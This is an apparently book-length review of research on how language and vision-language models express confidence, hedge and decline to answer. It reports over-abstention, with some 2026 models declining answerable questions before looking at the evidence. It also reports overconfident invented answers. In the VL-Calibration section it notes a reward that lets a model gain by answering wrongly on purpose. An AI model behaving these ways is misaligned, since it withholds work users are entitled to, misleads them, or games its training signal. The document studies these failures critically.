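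They looked for what such a retreat would require in Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's training text is public, so they could check which names it contained. They took facts about people, companies, products and skills, and replaced the real names with invented ones of a similar kind. Depending on the type of fact, the median real name in their samples appeared 112 to 1,989 times in the training text, while the median invented name appeared at most twice.

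A simple classifier on the models' internal activations could distinguish real names from invented ones, with an AUROC over 0.9 for models above 2 billion parameters. Another classifier could predict, just before the model completed the sentence, whether the completion would be specific or general. But the information about whether a name was real had no effect on what the models wrote. They strongly preferred specific completions whether or not they had seen the name, even when the researchers offered a correct general alternative.

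Pythia models, however, are base models, which have not been trained as assistants. In ordinary text, a place name usually follows "was born in", so a model that has learned to imitate such text will supply one. The experiment shows the starting point for post-training, but gives little evidence of how well post-training has built on it.

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, tested a post-trained model, Qwen3-4B, on 450 short stories with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. In one example, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box but not in the white one, and the question is whether it is in the blue one. The model can't know, but it could if the story also ruled out the red box. In stories that left the answer open, the model still expressed certainty 14% of the time when it had to complete a sentence in words, 27% when the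 prompt allowed "I don't know", and 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

The 80% figure is striking because the researchers counted any rating below 5 as uncertain. Part of it may come from the prompt, which required a rating before the model had answered. The result still suggests caution about numbers from a model that hasn't been trained to state them.

Mazzaccara and colleagues then broke the model's internal activity into simpler components and found 20 that pushed it towards words such as "might". They found no matching group for certainty, which seemed to be the default when those 20 were inactive. Suppressing the 20 components in stories that the model had handled correctly cut its expressions of uncertainty from 99% to 0%. Amplifying them corrected 32 of the 34 errors in words and turned 30 of 82 unwarranted answers into "I don't know", but changed only one of 241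 overconfident ratings. Words and abstentions therefore seem to depend partly on a shared signal that the ratings barely use. The evidence so far comes from one small model, but if the result holds in others, training a model to hedge might also improve its abstentions, while numerical ratings would need separate training.

### Frontier models in 2026

Recent models differ widely in how readily they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions on Arctic science and let them abstain. GPT-5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of the questions and GPT-5.6 Terra on none. The Gemini models abstained on about 6%, the Claude models on 36% to 49%, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship since September, on 63%.

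The test then replaced the correct option with another wrong one, so that abstaining was the only good response. Abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average. The largest increases were 11.1 points for Astra and 10.8 for Claude Fable 5.1, the only two that were statistically significant. Astra still picked a wrong option on about 26% of the questions. The models therefore differ mostly in how readily they abstain in general, and much less in how often they notice that the answer is missing. Astra's 63% abstention rate on the original questions isn't necessarily too high, since it may not have known those answers, but the rate alone doesn't show whether it did.

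*EarthRecord* (2026) shows more of the drawbacks of a high abstention rate. Its models are agents that use tools to examine satellite images, so they can misread an image as well as lack knowledge. The table gives the share of runs in which each model abstained on recognition questions and on questions it could answer by computation. The last column covers 12 questions without enough evidence to answer, which each model attempted three times.

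| Model | Recognition | Computation | Not enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.2% | 0.0% | 35 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.0% | 0.4% | 30 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.0% | 11.8% | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 4.6% | 0.0% | 35 of 36 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29.7% | 0.4% | 36 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38.8% | 0.7% | 36 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40.2% | 41.4% | 33 of 36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5 of 36 |

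Most of these models now decline to answer when the evidence is clearly missing. This is a change from the pattern in AbstentionBench, although 12 questions are a small sample. The models differ mainly on questions that have an answer. GPT-6.1 Sol abstained on recognition questions over six times as often as GPT-6 Sol, but on the questions without enough evidence it declined in one more run out of 36. It may also have avoided some wrong answers on the recognition questions.

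Many of the abstentions look premature. Astra declined 25 recognition questions in all three attempts, and Opus 5.5 got 12 of those right every time. Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra typically made two or three tool calls before abstaining, compared with five to ten before answering. They mostly hadn't looked at an image when they abstained, so those abstentions don't indicate a lack of evidence. Mohamadi and colleagues saw something similar in their logic puzzles, where models attributed many of their abstentions to time or effort.

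In February, Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5 and three other frontier models answered too readily. Some newer models decline too often. Developers can evidently change a model's abstention rate from one release to the next, just as Pan and colleagues could with a prompt, but getting a model to decline the right questions remains much harder.

### How people read a hedge

The participants in Kapoor and colleagues' user study saw confidence scores as numbers. When a model hedges in words, people's reliance on its answers also depends on how they interpret those words, and even a well-placed hedge helps only if they take it as intended.

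Developers often use another language model to judge what probability a phrase expresses, but this calls for caution. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models rank probability words in much the same order as people do but assign them higher probabilities. This applied to negative phrases as well as positive ones, and neither asking for an explanation nor changing the scale reliably corrected the difference.

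The bias can distort both measurement and training. When GPT-4o converted the ConfTuner model's hedges into numbers, it may have assigned them more confidence than a person would have. In RLMF, a language model picks the hedge to match a confidence score. If it uses "probably" for 80% and a reader takes the word to mean 70%, the reader will trust the answer less than the score warrants. Researchers could check for this by asking people what percentage confidence each hedged sentence conveys and comparing their answers with the model's accuracy.

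## Training vision-language models to admit what they cannot see

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input, so it can also make mistakes about what an image shows. In *Drawing the Line*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, how many suitcases in a photograph had tags. It answered three, but the correct answer was four. It probably missed a tag, which is an error of perception. If they had asked how many more tags were needed to make ten, the model could also have counted correctly and then subtracted wrongly.

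The model can also ignore the image. Asked the colour of a banana, it may answer yellow because bananas usually are, even if the one in the picture is green. This answer comes from a language prior, which is what the model would answer from the wording of the question alone. Language priors can harm calibration by making a model confident in an answer that isn't based on the picture.

The user can't tell from a single confidence of 40% whether the model may have misread the picture or got the arithmetic wrong. A sharper photograph might help with the first problem, but the user needs a calculator for the second. Researchers have mostly adapted methods developed for text, first teaching models to decline to answer and later training the confidence they state.

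### Painting the answer out of the picture

*Alignment for Honesty* and R-Tuning required finding questions that a particular model couldn't answer. With images, a developer can instead make a question unanswerable by removing the evidence. *Certainly Uncertain* (Chandu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a dataset of about 178,000 questions, half of which call for "I don't know".

| Type | Why the model should not give a definite answer | Questions |
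|---|---|---|
| Extraneous | The object or detail in question is missing from the image | 81,300 |
| Knowledge | The answer depends on facts outside the image | 24,200 |
| Complexity | The question is too complex for an exact answer | 24,200 |
| Temporal | The image can't settle what happened before or will happen next | 24,200 |
| Ambiguity | The question has several possible meanings | 24,200 |

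They class the temporal and ambiguous questions as aleatoric and the rest as epistemic. To make the extraneous questions, they identify an important object in a photograph, outline it with a segmentation model, and use an inpainting model to replace it with plausible background. For example, "What colour is the dog's collar?" can be answered from a photograph of a dog with a red collar, but not after the dog has been removed. GPT-4V wrote some of these questions to fit only the original image, and the rest came from an existing dataset.

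For the other four types, GPT-4 read a detailed caption and wrote one answerable and one unanswerable question about the same image. These pairs are weaker training material because the two questions differ in wording, so a model could learn to decline any question about the future without looking at the picture. With the painted images, only the picture changes, so the wording can't reveal whether the question is answerable.

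A model might still learn to associate traces of the editing with "I don't know". To prevent this, Chandu and colleagues tried painting out irrelevant objects in some of the answerable images too. Performance didn't change much, and they left these images out. Faulty examples are a bigger concern. One of the researchers checked about 6,000 of the painted test examples and discarded around 1,200, some because the inpainting had failed to remove the object. The researchers didn't check the training examples this way, so a sizeable share of them may be faulty too.

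In their 2024 preprint, Chandu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-VL-Chat on these data, on LLaVA's ordinary instruction data, and on both. The table shows accuracy on their test questions, where "I don't know" can be the right answer, and the ECE they report for "I don't know". For ECE, confidence is the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether its answer is correct. UNK-VQA is another test with unanswerable questions, VQAv2 has ordinary questions about photographs, and AMBER tests for hallucinated objects, attributes and relations.

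| Training data | Own test | ECE | UNK-VQA | VQAv2 | AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 63.9% | 0.79 | 41.3% | 73.0 | 87.7 |
| Ordinary instructions | 62.6% | 0.68 | 38.0% | 77.3 | 86.8 |
| CertainlyUncertain | 78.6% | 0.31 | 60.7% | 69.8 | 81.3 |
| Both | 79.7% | 0.37 | 59.7% | 77.3 | 85.9 |

Training on both sets kept the gain on unanswerable questions without lowering the VQAv2 score, compared with training on ordinary instructions alone. Leaving out the ordinary instructions lowered it sharply. LLaVA-1.5 7B scored 50.0 on VQAv2 when trained on CertainlyUncertain in place of its usual instruction data, against 76.9 with the usual data and 77.4 with the mixture. Part of that drop must come from the lack of ordinary instructions rather than from learning to decline. Qwen-VL-Chat's AMBER score fell with every set of training data, which the researchers attribute to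 a lack of "I don't know" examples about the attributes and relations of absent objects. The mixture raised LLaVA-1.5 7B's AMBER score from 84.6 to 86.6.

The paper also compared training methods. R-Tuning's relabelling reached 78.3% accuracy on its test, about the same as plain fine-tuning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other, reached only 69.3% and left the ECE at 0.78. Replacing low-probability answers with "I don't know", without any training, gave 66.9%.

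Chandu and colleagues propose a new measure, confidence-weighted accuracy, and suggest that it could serve as a training reward. It would be a poor one. A fully correct answer with confidence q scores q and a wrong one scores −q, so if the chance of being right is p, the expected score is:

pq − (1 − p)q = (2p − 1)q

This is highest at q = 1 when p is above 0.5, and at q = 0 when p is below 0.5. So the measure isn't a proper scoring rule, and a model trained on it would learn to claim complete certainty about anything more likely to be right than wrong.

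### Declining what this model cannot see or does not know

CertainlyUncertain's labels are the same for every model, so they don't reflect what a given model can recognise. A small model may fail to identify a bird that a larger one can. Wang and colleagues therefore combine unanswerable questions with questions sorted by the model's performance.

They sample several answers to each question from LLaVA-1.5 and use the share of correct answers as the model's confidence. They label questions with confidence above 0.8 as known, below 0.2 as unknown, and in between as mixed. They also add questions that no model could answer from the image. Some are existing questions paired with an unrelated image, and others, written by GPT-4o, contain a false premise or ask for something the image doesn't show.

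The model is then fine-tuned on about 11,000 examples, a quarter of them refusals, with the mixed questions left out. Next comes preference training on about 24,000 pairs. For known questions, the correct answer is preferred to a refusal. For unknown ones, a refusal is preferred to a wrong answer. Each mixed question has two pairs, one preferring the correct answer to a wrong one and the other preferring a refusal to a wrong one. If c is the model's confidence, the loss is:

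loss = c × loss(correct over wrong) + (1 − c) × loss(refusal over wrong)

If the model answers a question correctly six times in ten, the correct answer has a weight of 0.6 and declining has a weight of 0.4. Plain fine-tuning cannot use such a question, because any single target response would be misleading.

The table shows the percentages of questions that LLaVA-1.5 7B got right, got wrong and declined to answer on four datasets not used in training. A-OKVQA requires common sense and general knowledge, GQA tests reasoning about everyday scenes, MMBench covers a wide range of skills, and MMMU has university-level questions.

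| Training | A-OKVQA | GQA | MMBench | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 / 21.4 / 0 | 59.7 / 40.3 / 0 | 62.8 / 37.2 / 0 | 34.7 / 65.3 / 0 |
| "I don't know" tuning | 55.5 / 8.3 / 36.2 | 50.5 / 25.7 / 23.9 | 46.4 / 14.5 / 39.1 | 15.2 / 15.1 / 69.7 |
| Preference training added | 72.2 / 10.1 / 17.6 | 60.4 / 26.6 / 13.0 | 58.4 / 23.5 / 18.1 | 19.7 / 23.7 / 56.7 |

Fine-tuning alone made the model far too cautious on A-OKVQA, where it cut errors by 13 points but correct answers by 23. Preference training recovered most of the correct answers and brought back few errors. On GQA, accuracy after preference training was slightly above the original model's, and errors fell by 14 points. Results were worse on MMMU, where the model lost 15 points of correct answers, though some were presumably lucky guesses among the options.

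VizWiz is a set of photographs and questions from blind people, and some of the questions can't be answered from the photograph. LLaVA originally declined to answer 9% of these unanswerable questions. It declined 76% after fine-tuning and 70% after preference training.

It is less clear how much the weighting by confidence adds. On the unfamiliar datasets, ordinary DPO on the same pairs had an average score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 26.1, compared with 31.7 for the weighted version. For the 13B model, the difference was only 1.3 points.

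A typical refusal, "Sorry, I can't help with that", doesn't show whether the picture lacks the answer or the model lacks the knowledge. Wang and colleagues report that a small classifier on the model's internal activations can separate the two cases with high accuracy. Some of that accuracy may come from differences in style, since GPT-4o wrote many of the unanswerable questions but not the others. If the activations do distinguish the two cases, a model could learn to ask for a better picture when that would help.

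### Confidence at every step

If a model misreads an image near the start of a response, the rest of the response can be wrong too. *MMBoundary* (He, Polisetty and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that mistakes a drum for a shield, reasons sensibly about shields, and ends up confident in a wrong answer. The method trains the model to attach a confidence phrase to each sentence, such as "but I can't confirm this" or "with total certainty", so that it expresses doubt in the sentence that contains the mistake.

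The training starts by estimating the model's uncertainty about each sentence from four signals. Three come from its token probabilities: the average log probability, the average entropy, and a log probability weighted toward the words that matter most to the meaning. The fourth measures how well the sentence matches the image, using CLIP, a model that places pictures and texts in a common space. A weighted average of the four determines one of five confidence levels, and the researchers insert a phrase for that level after the sentence. The levels are relative to the distribution of scores in the dataset, so if the scores followed a normal curve, about 84% of sentences would fall into the top two levels, however often the model was wrong.

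After fine-tuning on these responses, reinforcement learning adds three rewards. One pays for sentences that agree with a reference chain of reasoning written by GPT-4o. The others are, for a stated confidence c:

accuracy reward = 1 − 2(correct − c)²

self-consistency reward = 1 − 2(internal confidence − c)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0. The method aims for both ordinary and faithful calibration, which can conflict. Suppose a sentence is wrong but the internal confidence is 0.8. The accuracy reward is highest at c = 0 and the self-consistency reward at c = 0.8, so with equal weights the combined reward is highest at c = 0.4.

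He and colleagues measured ECE for whole answers and for individual steps, and compared their method with SaySelf and other text methods.

| Dataset | SaySelf, answer / step ECE | MMBoundary, answer / step ECE | MMBoundary without reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | 0.345 / 0.384 | 0.316 / 0.304 | 0.392 / 0.427 |
| ScienceVQA | 0.386 / 0.462 | 0.354 / 0.392 | 0.419 / 0.481 |
| CulturalVQA (not in training) | 0.375 / 0.437 | 0.337 / 0.361 | 0.408 / 0.456 |

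The step-level figures were 7 to 8 points better than SaySelf's, and the answer-level figures were 3 to 4 points better. The method was also more accurate than any rival, scoring 83.5% on A-OKVQA against 78.8% for the next best. Without reinforcement learning, it did worse than SaySelf, so fine-tuning on internal signals alone was not enough to beat it. Removing the image-matching signal raised the step error on A-OKVQA from 0.304 to 0.354, about as much as removing one of the text signals did.

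Even in the best of these results, confidence and accuracy differ by about 30 percentage points. The step-level scores also depend on the reference chains, so a true statement might not count as correct if it is missing from GPT-4o's chain.

### Separate scores for seeing and reasoning

Both the supervised fine-tuning and the step-by-step phrases leave the user to work out what kind of mistake the model fears. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, have the model state two numbers. It describes what it sees, reasons from the description, answers, and then gives a visual confidence v and a reasoning confidence r, each from 0 to 10 and then rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The overall confidence is their harmonic mean:

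overall confidence = 2vr / (v + r)

If v is 0.3 and r is 0.9, their harmonic mean is 0.54 / 1.2 = 0.45, while their ordinary average is 0.60. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower score, which makes sense because good reasoning can't make up for misreading the picture. It is still a rule of thumb. If the two scores were independent chances of success and the answer needed both, the chance of a right answer would be their product, 0.27.

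Overall confidence can be trained as in RLCR, with a Brier penalty for differing from the correctness of the answer. Visual confidence is harder to train, because the training data have no labels for whether the model described the picture correctly. Xiao and colleagues construct a substitute for these labels from two measurements.

For grounding, they hide 80% of the image at random and run the model again over the description it has already written. At each word they compare the probabilities for the next token with and without the hidden parts, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. A small average divergence D suggests that the model would have written much the same thing without seeing the picture. For certainty, they use the average entropy H of the token probabilities, which is high when many different words seemed plausible.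 The visual certainty score is:

S = log D − log H

Suppose one description has D = 0.8 and H = 0.4, and another has D = 0.1 and H = 0.5. Their scores are ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61. The method then standardizes each score against the training batch and maps it to the range from 0 to 1. With a batch mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the targets would be about 0.77 and 0.25.

Both measurements are needed because a model can depend heavily on a blurred picture and still be uncertain between two readings of it, or it can be quite certain of a description that it would have written without the picture.

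The full reward, with y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, is:

reward = y − 2(overall confidence − y)² − 0.4(v − visual target)²

A last refinement adjusts the penalty on each word in a visual description when the response did worse than its group. Words with low visual certainty receive up to 10% more of the penalty, and words with high certainty up to 10% less.

The visual target is relative to the batch, so its average is close to 0.5 whether the model reads most pictures well or badly, much like the even split in R-Tuning's entropy variant. It is therefore not a probability of having seen correctly. The reasoning confidence has no separate target, and the model learns it only through the overall score.

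Doubling the Brier penalty's weight, as here, again lets a model get a higher reward on hard questions by answering wrongly on purpose, and Tan and colleagues saw accuracy collapse with such a reward. Accuracy didn't collapse here, even on MathVision's competition problems, most of which the 4B model gets wrong. A developer who copies these weights should still watch accuracy during training.

### What the separate scores achieved

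Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models on 12,000 visual reasoning problems and tested them on 13 benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science. They also retrained the same models with text methods, including ConfTuner, Rewarding Doubt and RLCR. RLCR did best of the text methods. The table gives averages for the 4B model and shows what each part of their method added.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
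|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| RLCR, one confidence | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| Two confidences, no visual target | 70.1% | 0.682 | 0.164 |
| Visual target from entropy only | 68.8% | 0.723 | 0.119 |
| Visual target from masking only | 70.9% | 0.721 | 0.124 |
| Visual target from both | 71.5% | 0.751 | 0.121 |
| Full VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |

RLCR, a text method applied almost unchanged, accounts for most of the reduction in ECE. VL-Calibration then removes about two fifths of the remaining ECE. Asking the model for two confidence scores instead of one had no effect by itself, and the gain came from giving the visual score a training target. Combining masking with entropy didn't lower ECE more than entropy alone, but it improved accuracy and AUROC, and training with only one of them was unstable.

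With the 8B model, ECE fell from 0.401 to 0.071, compared with 0.171 for RLCR. The method also worked on a 30B model and on InternVL3.5-4B, where its ECE was 0.103 against RLCR's 0.209. The gains varied by benchmark. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, the 4B model's ECE was 0.335, hardly better than RLCR's 0.340, and on MathVista its accuracy was four points lower than RLCR's. The researchers report that the average gains over RLCR are statistically significant, but they tested this by running the trained models five times, which doesn't measure how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

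To test the certainty score that substitutes for perception labels, Gemini 3 Pro judged 1,500 image descriptions by the untrained 4B model. The score separated correct descriptions from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.746, better than the alternatives tested but far from reliable. Having Gemini judge every description during training would have cost about $43,200 per run, whereas the extra pass with a masked image adds about 11% to the training time.

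The amount of masking affects calibration more than the researchers suggest when they call the measure robust. Hiding 20% of the image gave an ECE of 0.188, worse than RLCR, and hiding all of it gave 0.142. Blurring the whole image worked almost as well as hiding 80%.

For a more direct test, they removed the images from DynaMath, a set of visual mathematics problems, and kept the text.

| 4B model | Average confidence with image | Without image |
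|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.926 | 0.698 |
| RLCR | 0.937 | 0.532 |
| VL-Calibration | 0.834 | 0.218 |

A model should have very little confidence when the image is missing, and VL-Calibration comes closest to that even though it was not trained on missing images. But a missing image is the easiest case to notice, and users are more likely to encounter a blurred label or a half-hidden object. Visual hallucination was still the main cause of overconfident errors among 1,000 responses that the researchers examined by hand.

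They also found that the two scores often differ. When visual confidence was between 0.8 and 0.9, reasoning confidence ranged from 0.1 to 1. They concluded that the scores capture separate sources of uncertainty. The spread shows that the scores can differ, but not that visual confidence reflects errors in perceiving the image and reasoning confidence reflects errors in logic.

### Calibration in medical images

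A language prior is especially risky in medicine, because a plausible diagnosis for the symptoms in the question may have nothing to do with the scan. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, check for this by testing the model on all four combinations of image present or absent and text intact or damaged. If confidence stays about the same without the scan but drops when the text is damaged, the model is relying on the wording.

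They use the comparison in one term of a fine-tuning loss to tie confidence to how well the image and text match. The loss also contains a Brier-style penalty, a term that keeps confidence from drifting to 0 or 1, and a term that keeps the model's answers close to those it gave before fine-tuning. Across three medical benchmarks and two models, MedGemma 4B and Qwen2-VL 7B, calibration error fell by at least 60% and the models' ability to separate right answers from wrong ones improved by at least 26%, without loss of accuracy. These changes are relative, so a 60% reduction could mean a fall from 0.40 to 0.16 or from 0.10 to 0.04, results that a doctor would treat differently.

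### Whether the confidence depends on what the model wrote

VL-Calibration's visual confidence is supposed to reflect the description the model has just written, so changing the description should change the confidence. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the trained models and in the Qwen3-VL models they started from. It extended the answer-swapping test of Seo and colleagues to three parts of a response: the visual description, the reasoning and the answer.

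Another model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, generated five alternatives for each part. The researchers swapped in each alternative separately and measured how much the tested model's probabilities for the confidence scores changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted confidence as nearly unchanged when the divergence was at most 0.1. The table gives the share of such cases across four mathematics benchmarks.

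| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL-4B | After VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Visual description | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

The figures may overstate the problem, because the visual alternatives were supposed to be different descriptions that still fit the image and led to the same answer. If both descriptions are correct, confidence should stay the same. The alternative reasoning also had to reach the same answer. Some of the replacements will have contained mistakes, but the test doesn't separate those from harmless rewording.

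The two columns are also hard to compare because Qwen3-VL outputs one confidence score, while VL-Calibration outputs two and Yang and colleagues average their divergences. Suppose a new description changes the visual score by 0.16 and leaves the reasoning score alone, as the design intends. The average is 0.08, so the case counts as unchanged, but a shift of 0.16 in a single confidence score would count as a change. This could account for part of the rise from 40% to over 80%. The rise was also much smaller with the 8B models, from 64–73% to 70–79%.

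Replacing the answer is a fairer test, since different answers can't all be right. The high figures in that row suggest that the weakness Seo and colleagues found in text models also affects vision-language models. Even in this test, changing only the final answer shouldn't affect the visual score, and this again favours the untrained model in the comparison.

In a different test, Yang and colleagues hid some or all of the model's own description and reasoning from it when it stated its confidence, but left the question, image and answer available. Confidence fell slightly as they hid up to 75% of the text, then rose when they hid all of it. Their measure of the effect, TGS-self, is the average confidence with the text minus the average without it. For the 4B model, it went from 0.043 before VL-Calibration to −0.012 after, and for the 8B model from 0.079 to −0.018. The 4B figure after training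 is not significantly different from zero.

They interpret a value near zero as a sign that the model ignores its reasoning, but the average difference can be zero even when the reasoning affects every score. This happens, for example, if reading its reasoning raises a model's confidence by 0.2 on half of the questions and lowers it by 0.2 on the others. A model that was perfectly calibrated both with and without its reasoning would always score zero, because its average confidence would equal its accuracy in both cases. The measure can detect a general tendency to gain or lose confidence, but not whether confidence rose on right answers and fell on wrong ones.

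The strongest evidence comes from a test in which the researchers put one error into a correct response and measured how far the model's confidence dropped. The error was in the visual description (such as a wrong count or colour), the reasoning, or the answer. For the 4B model, the average drop across the three kinds of error and ten benchmarks was 0.059 before VL-Calibration training and 0.053 after it. For the 8B model, it was 0.084 before and 0.065 after. The effect was weakest for errors in the visual description.

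The models react to errors, but only slightly, and training didn't help. Some errors were easy to miss, since another model that saw both versions side by side picked out the faulty one only 72% to 76% of the time. And when the mistake was in the description or the reasoning, the final answer was still correct, so a score meant to predict whether the answer is right didn't need to fall much. That reason doesn't justify a small drop in VL-Calibration's visual score, which is supposed to rate the description itself.

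Yang and colleagues also found that Qwen3-VL-4B expressed doubt, with phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck", in 22.5% of its responses before VL-Calibration and 57.2% after. They measured the model's confidence just before each phrase and again at the end of the sentence. Confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases before training and 49.0% after, with no general tendency to fall. A recheck can confirm a result, so confidence needn't always fall, but the lack of any such tendency suggests that these phrases are partly a habit of style, and users shouldn't take them as a warning.

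These tests cast doubt on whether a low visual score from VL-Calibration points to a mistake in what the model says it saw. They are compatible with the findings that the method's overall confidence matches accuracy on the original benchmarks and falls sharply when the image is missing. The model may judge its chances directly from the picture and the question, without rereading its own description. Kadavath and colleagues showed that text models can predict their success from the question alone, and such predictions can be useful.

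Yang and colleagues also tested the models on parts of GQA and MM-Vet, which cover a broader range of images than the mathematics benchmarks. This less prominent result may matter more to developers.

| Model | GQA, ECE before → after | GQA, AUROC | MM-Vet, ECE | MM-Vet, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.200 → 0.223 | 0.624 → 0.614 | 0.317 → 0.352 | 0.695 → 0.707 |
| 8B | 0.338 → 0.246 | 0.610 → 0.600 | 0.405 → 0.344 | 0.629 → 0.627 |

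On these images, VL-Calibration made calibration worse for the 4B model and better for the 8B model, but AUROC hardly changed for either. The training changed how much confidence the models stated without making that confidence a better guide to which answers were right.

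## Charts, tables, diagrams and documents

VL-Calibration improved confidence on mathematical diagrams but was hardly any better at separating right from wrong answers about everyday photographs, so results for one kind of image may not hold for another. Charts, tables, diagrams and laid-out documents are structured visual data, meaning images that encode data or relations by convention. A smudge over one label in a chart can make a question unanswerable, while a smudge over one window in a photograph of a street changes very little.

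### Two gaps in one bar chart

Suppose a bar chart shows how many people visited four museums last year. The vertical axis runs from 0 to 80,000 in steps of 20,000. Each bar has its value printed above it and the museum's name below. The second bar ends halfway between 40,000 and 60,000.

If a blur covers the number above a bar in a chart, a reader can still estimate the value from the axis. A good answer is "about 50,000, judging by the height of the bar". Declining to answer would be over-abstention, and "50,300" would be more precise than the blurred chart supports.

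If the blur covers the name below the bar instead, nothing else in the chart shows it. The best answer is that the second museum had about 50,000 visitors but its name is unreadable. A model that knows the city's museums could suggest a likely name, but it would be guessing from a language prior.

The same blur may not matter if the question is which museum had the most visitors. The model can still answer if the third bar is the tallest and its name is legible. Damage to the axis is more serious, though if only the "40,000" is missing, the reader can infer it from the even spacing. If all the axis numbers and printed values are missing, the reader can see which bars are taller but can't tell the value of any of them.

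An invented value also looks just like a real reading. A reader can see at a glance that a photograph doesn't contain the dog a model described, but has to go back to the chart's axis to check a value such as "50,000". Training a model to decline whenever part of a chart is blurred would lose answers that a careful reader could give, while training it always to infer the missing part would produce false readings.

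### Unreadable labels in scientific figures

Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, test both cases. They built a benchmark, SciFigBench, from 250 bar, line and pie charts in 187 research papers (an unrelated benchmark from October 2026 has the same name). Text-recognition software located the labels, GPT-4o proposed which ones to blur, and people confirmed or replaced its choices. This produced 228 figures with a label that nobody could recover and 215 with one that a reader could infer from the rest of the figure.

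Each model then answered a question about the blurred label, with no hint that anything was wrong. GPT-4o judged whether the response admitted a problem, whether it gave a specific answer, and whether that answer was correct. A response such as "the label is obscured but appears to be X" counts as both admitting the problem and inventing an answer.

In one figure, the researchers blurred the label "Academic Funding". GPT-5.2's answer was "Customer Support", a category that appears nowhere in the chart. The table shows the results for all eight models. Reasoning accuracy was measured on 1,000 ordinary questions about the undamaged figures. The last column is an average score for rejecting false or unanswerable questions, where 1 is perfect.

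| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Admitted that a label was unreadable | Correct when naming a recoverable label | Rejected bad questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.0% | 71% | 66% | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.4% | 8% | 59% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58.4% | 15% | 29% | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.0% | 7% | 22% | 0.57 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.5% | 19% | 34% | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 40.6% | 7% | 24% | 0.45 |
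| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 8% | 14% | 0.45 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 8.6% | 5% | 15% | 0.21 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro read and described undamaged figures about equally well. For the unrecoverable labels, GPT-5.2 gave a specific answer 96% of the time and reported a problem only 8% of the time, while Gemini reported a problem 71% of the time. (One figure caption gives 90%, but the table and the text give 71%.) The 71% includes any responses that reported a problem and then guessed, so the share that reported a problem without guessing may be lower.

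The models' specific answers on the unrecoverable labels were right only 5% to 14% of the time. Under the three-way rewards of Wei and colleagues and Mohamadi and colleagues, a penalty of 0.2 points per error would be enough to make declining better than guessing.

For recoverable labels, whether a model should answer depends on how accurate it is. GPT-5.2 was right 59% of the time when it named one. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses one, it should answer, because it would average 0.59 − 0.41 = 0.18 points. Gemma was right only 14% of the time, so it should decline, even though a person could work out the label. Training targets would therefore have to reflect what the particular model can infer, as R-Tuning's do for facts.

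Oamen and colleagues calculate accuracy on recoverable labels only from responses that gave a specific answer, and they don't report how often a model declined to give one. A model that answered only for the easiest labels could score well. Gemini's results therefore show that it often notices damage, but not how many useful inferences it withholds.

The models did better when the question itself was flawed. Some questions mentioned an element that wasn't in the chart, such as a benchmark line at 20. Others contained a wrong value, such as 20 where the chart showed 14, and others asked for something the chart couldn't supply, such as the statistical significance of a difference. This last kind was the easiest to reject. Even Gemma scored 0.93 on it, but only 0.17 on questions about missing elements.

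The instructions may partly explain the difference between GPT-5.2's score of 0.81 on bad questions and its 8% admission rate on blurred labels. The prompt for the bad questions told the model to say clearly if something wasn't in the figure, but the questions about blurred labels came with no such instruction.

The researchers also asked for open descriptions of the blurred figures. GPT-5.2 mentioned the unreadable label in 23% of its descriptions, compared with 8% of its direct answers, while Gemini mentioned it in 59% of its descriptions and 71% of its direct answers. Oamen and colleagues suggest that a direct question pushes GPT-5.2 toward a definite answer. That fits the incentives Kalai and colleagues describe, but the two rates are hard to compare because a description can simply leave out a label.

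In another test, the researchers put two or three false claims into each of 100 captions and asked models to describe the figures. GPT-5.2 and Gemini each followed the figure rather than the caption 89% of the time, and Phi-4 did so 5% of the time. So GPT-5.2 can follow the image when the text is misleading, but it responds poorly when the image provides no useful information.

All of these scores depend on GPT-4o's judgments. Human checkers found invented content in 30 figure descriptions, but GPT-4o had flagged only two of them. The blurred labels are easier to judge because GPT-4o looks at one known element, but the human check didn't cover them. Newer models may also behave differently, since most of those in *EarthRecord* declined to answer when the evidence was clearly missing, though that test used satellite images.

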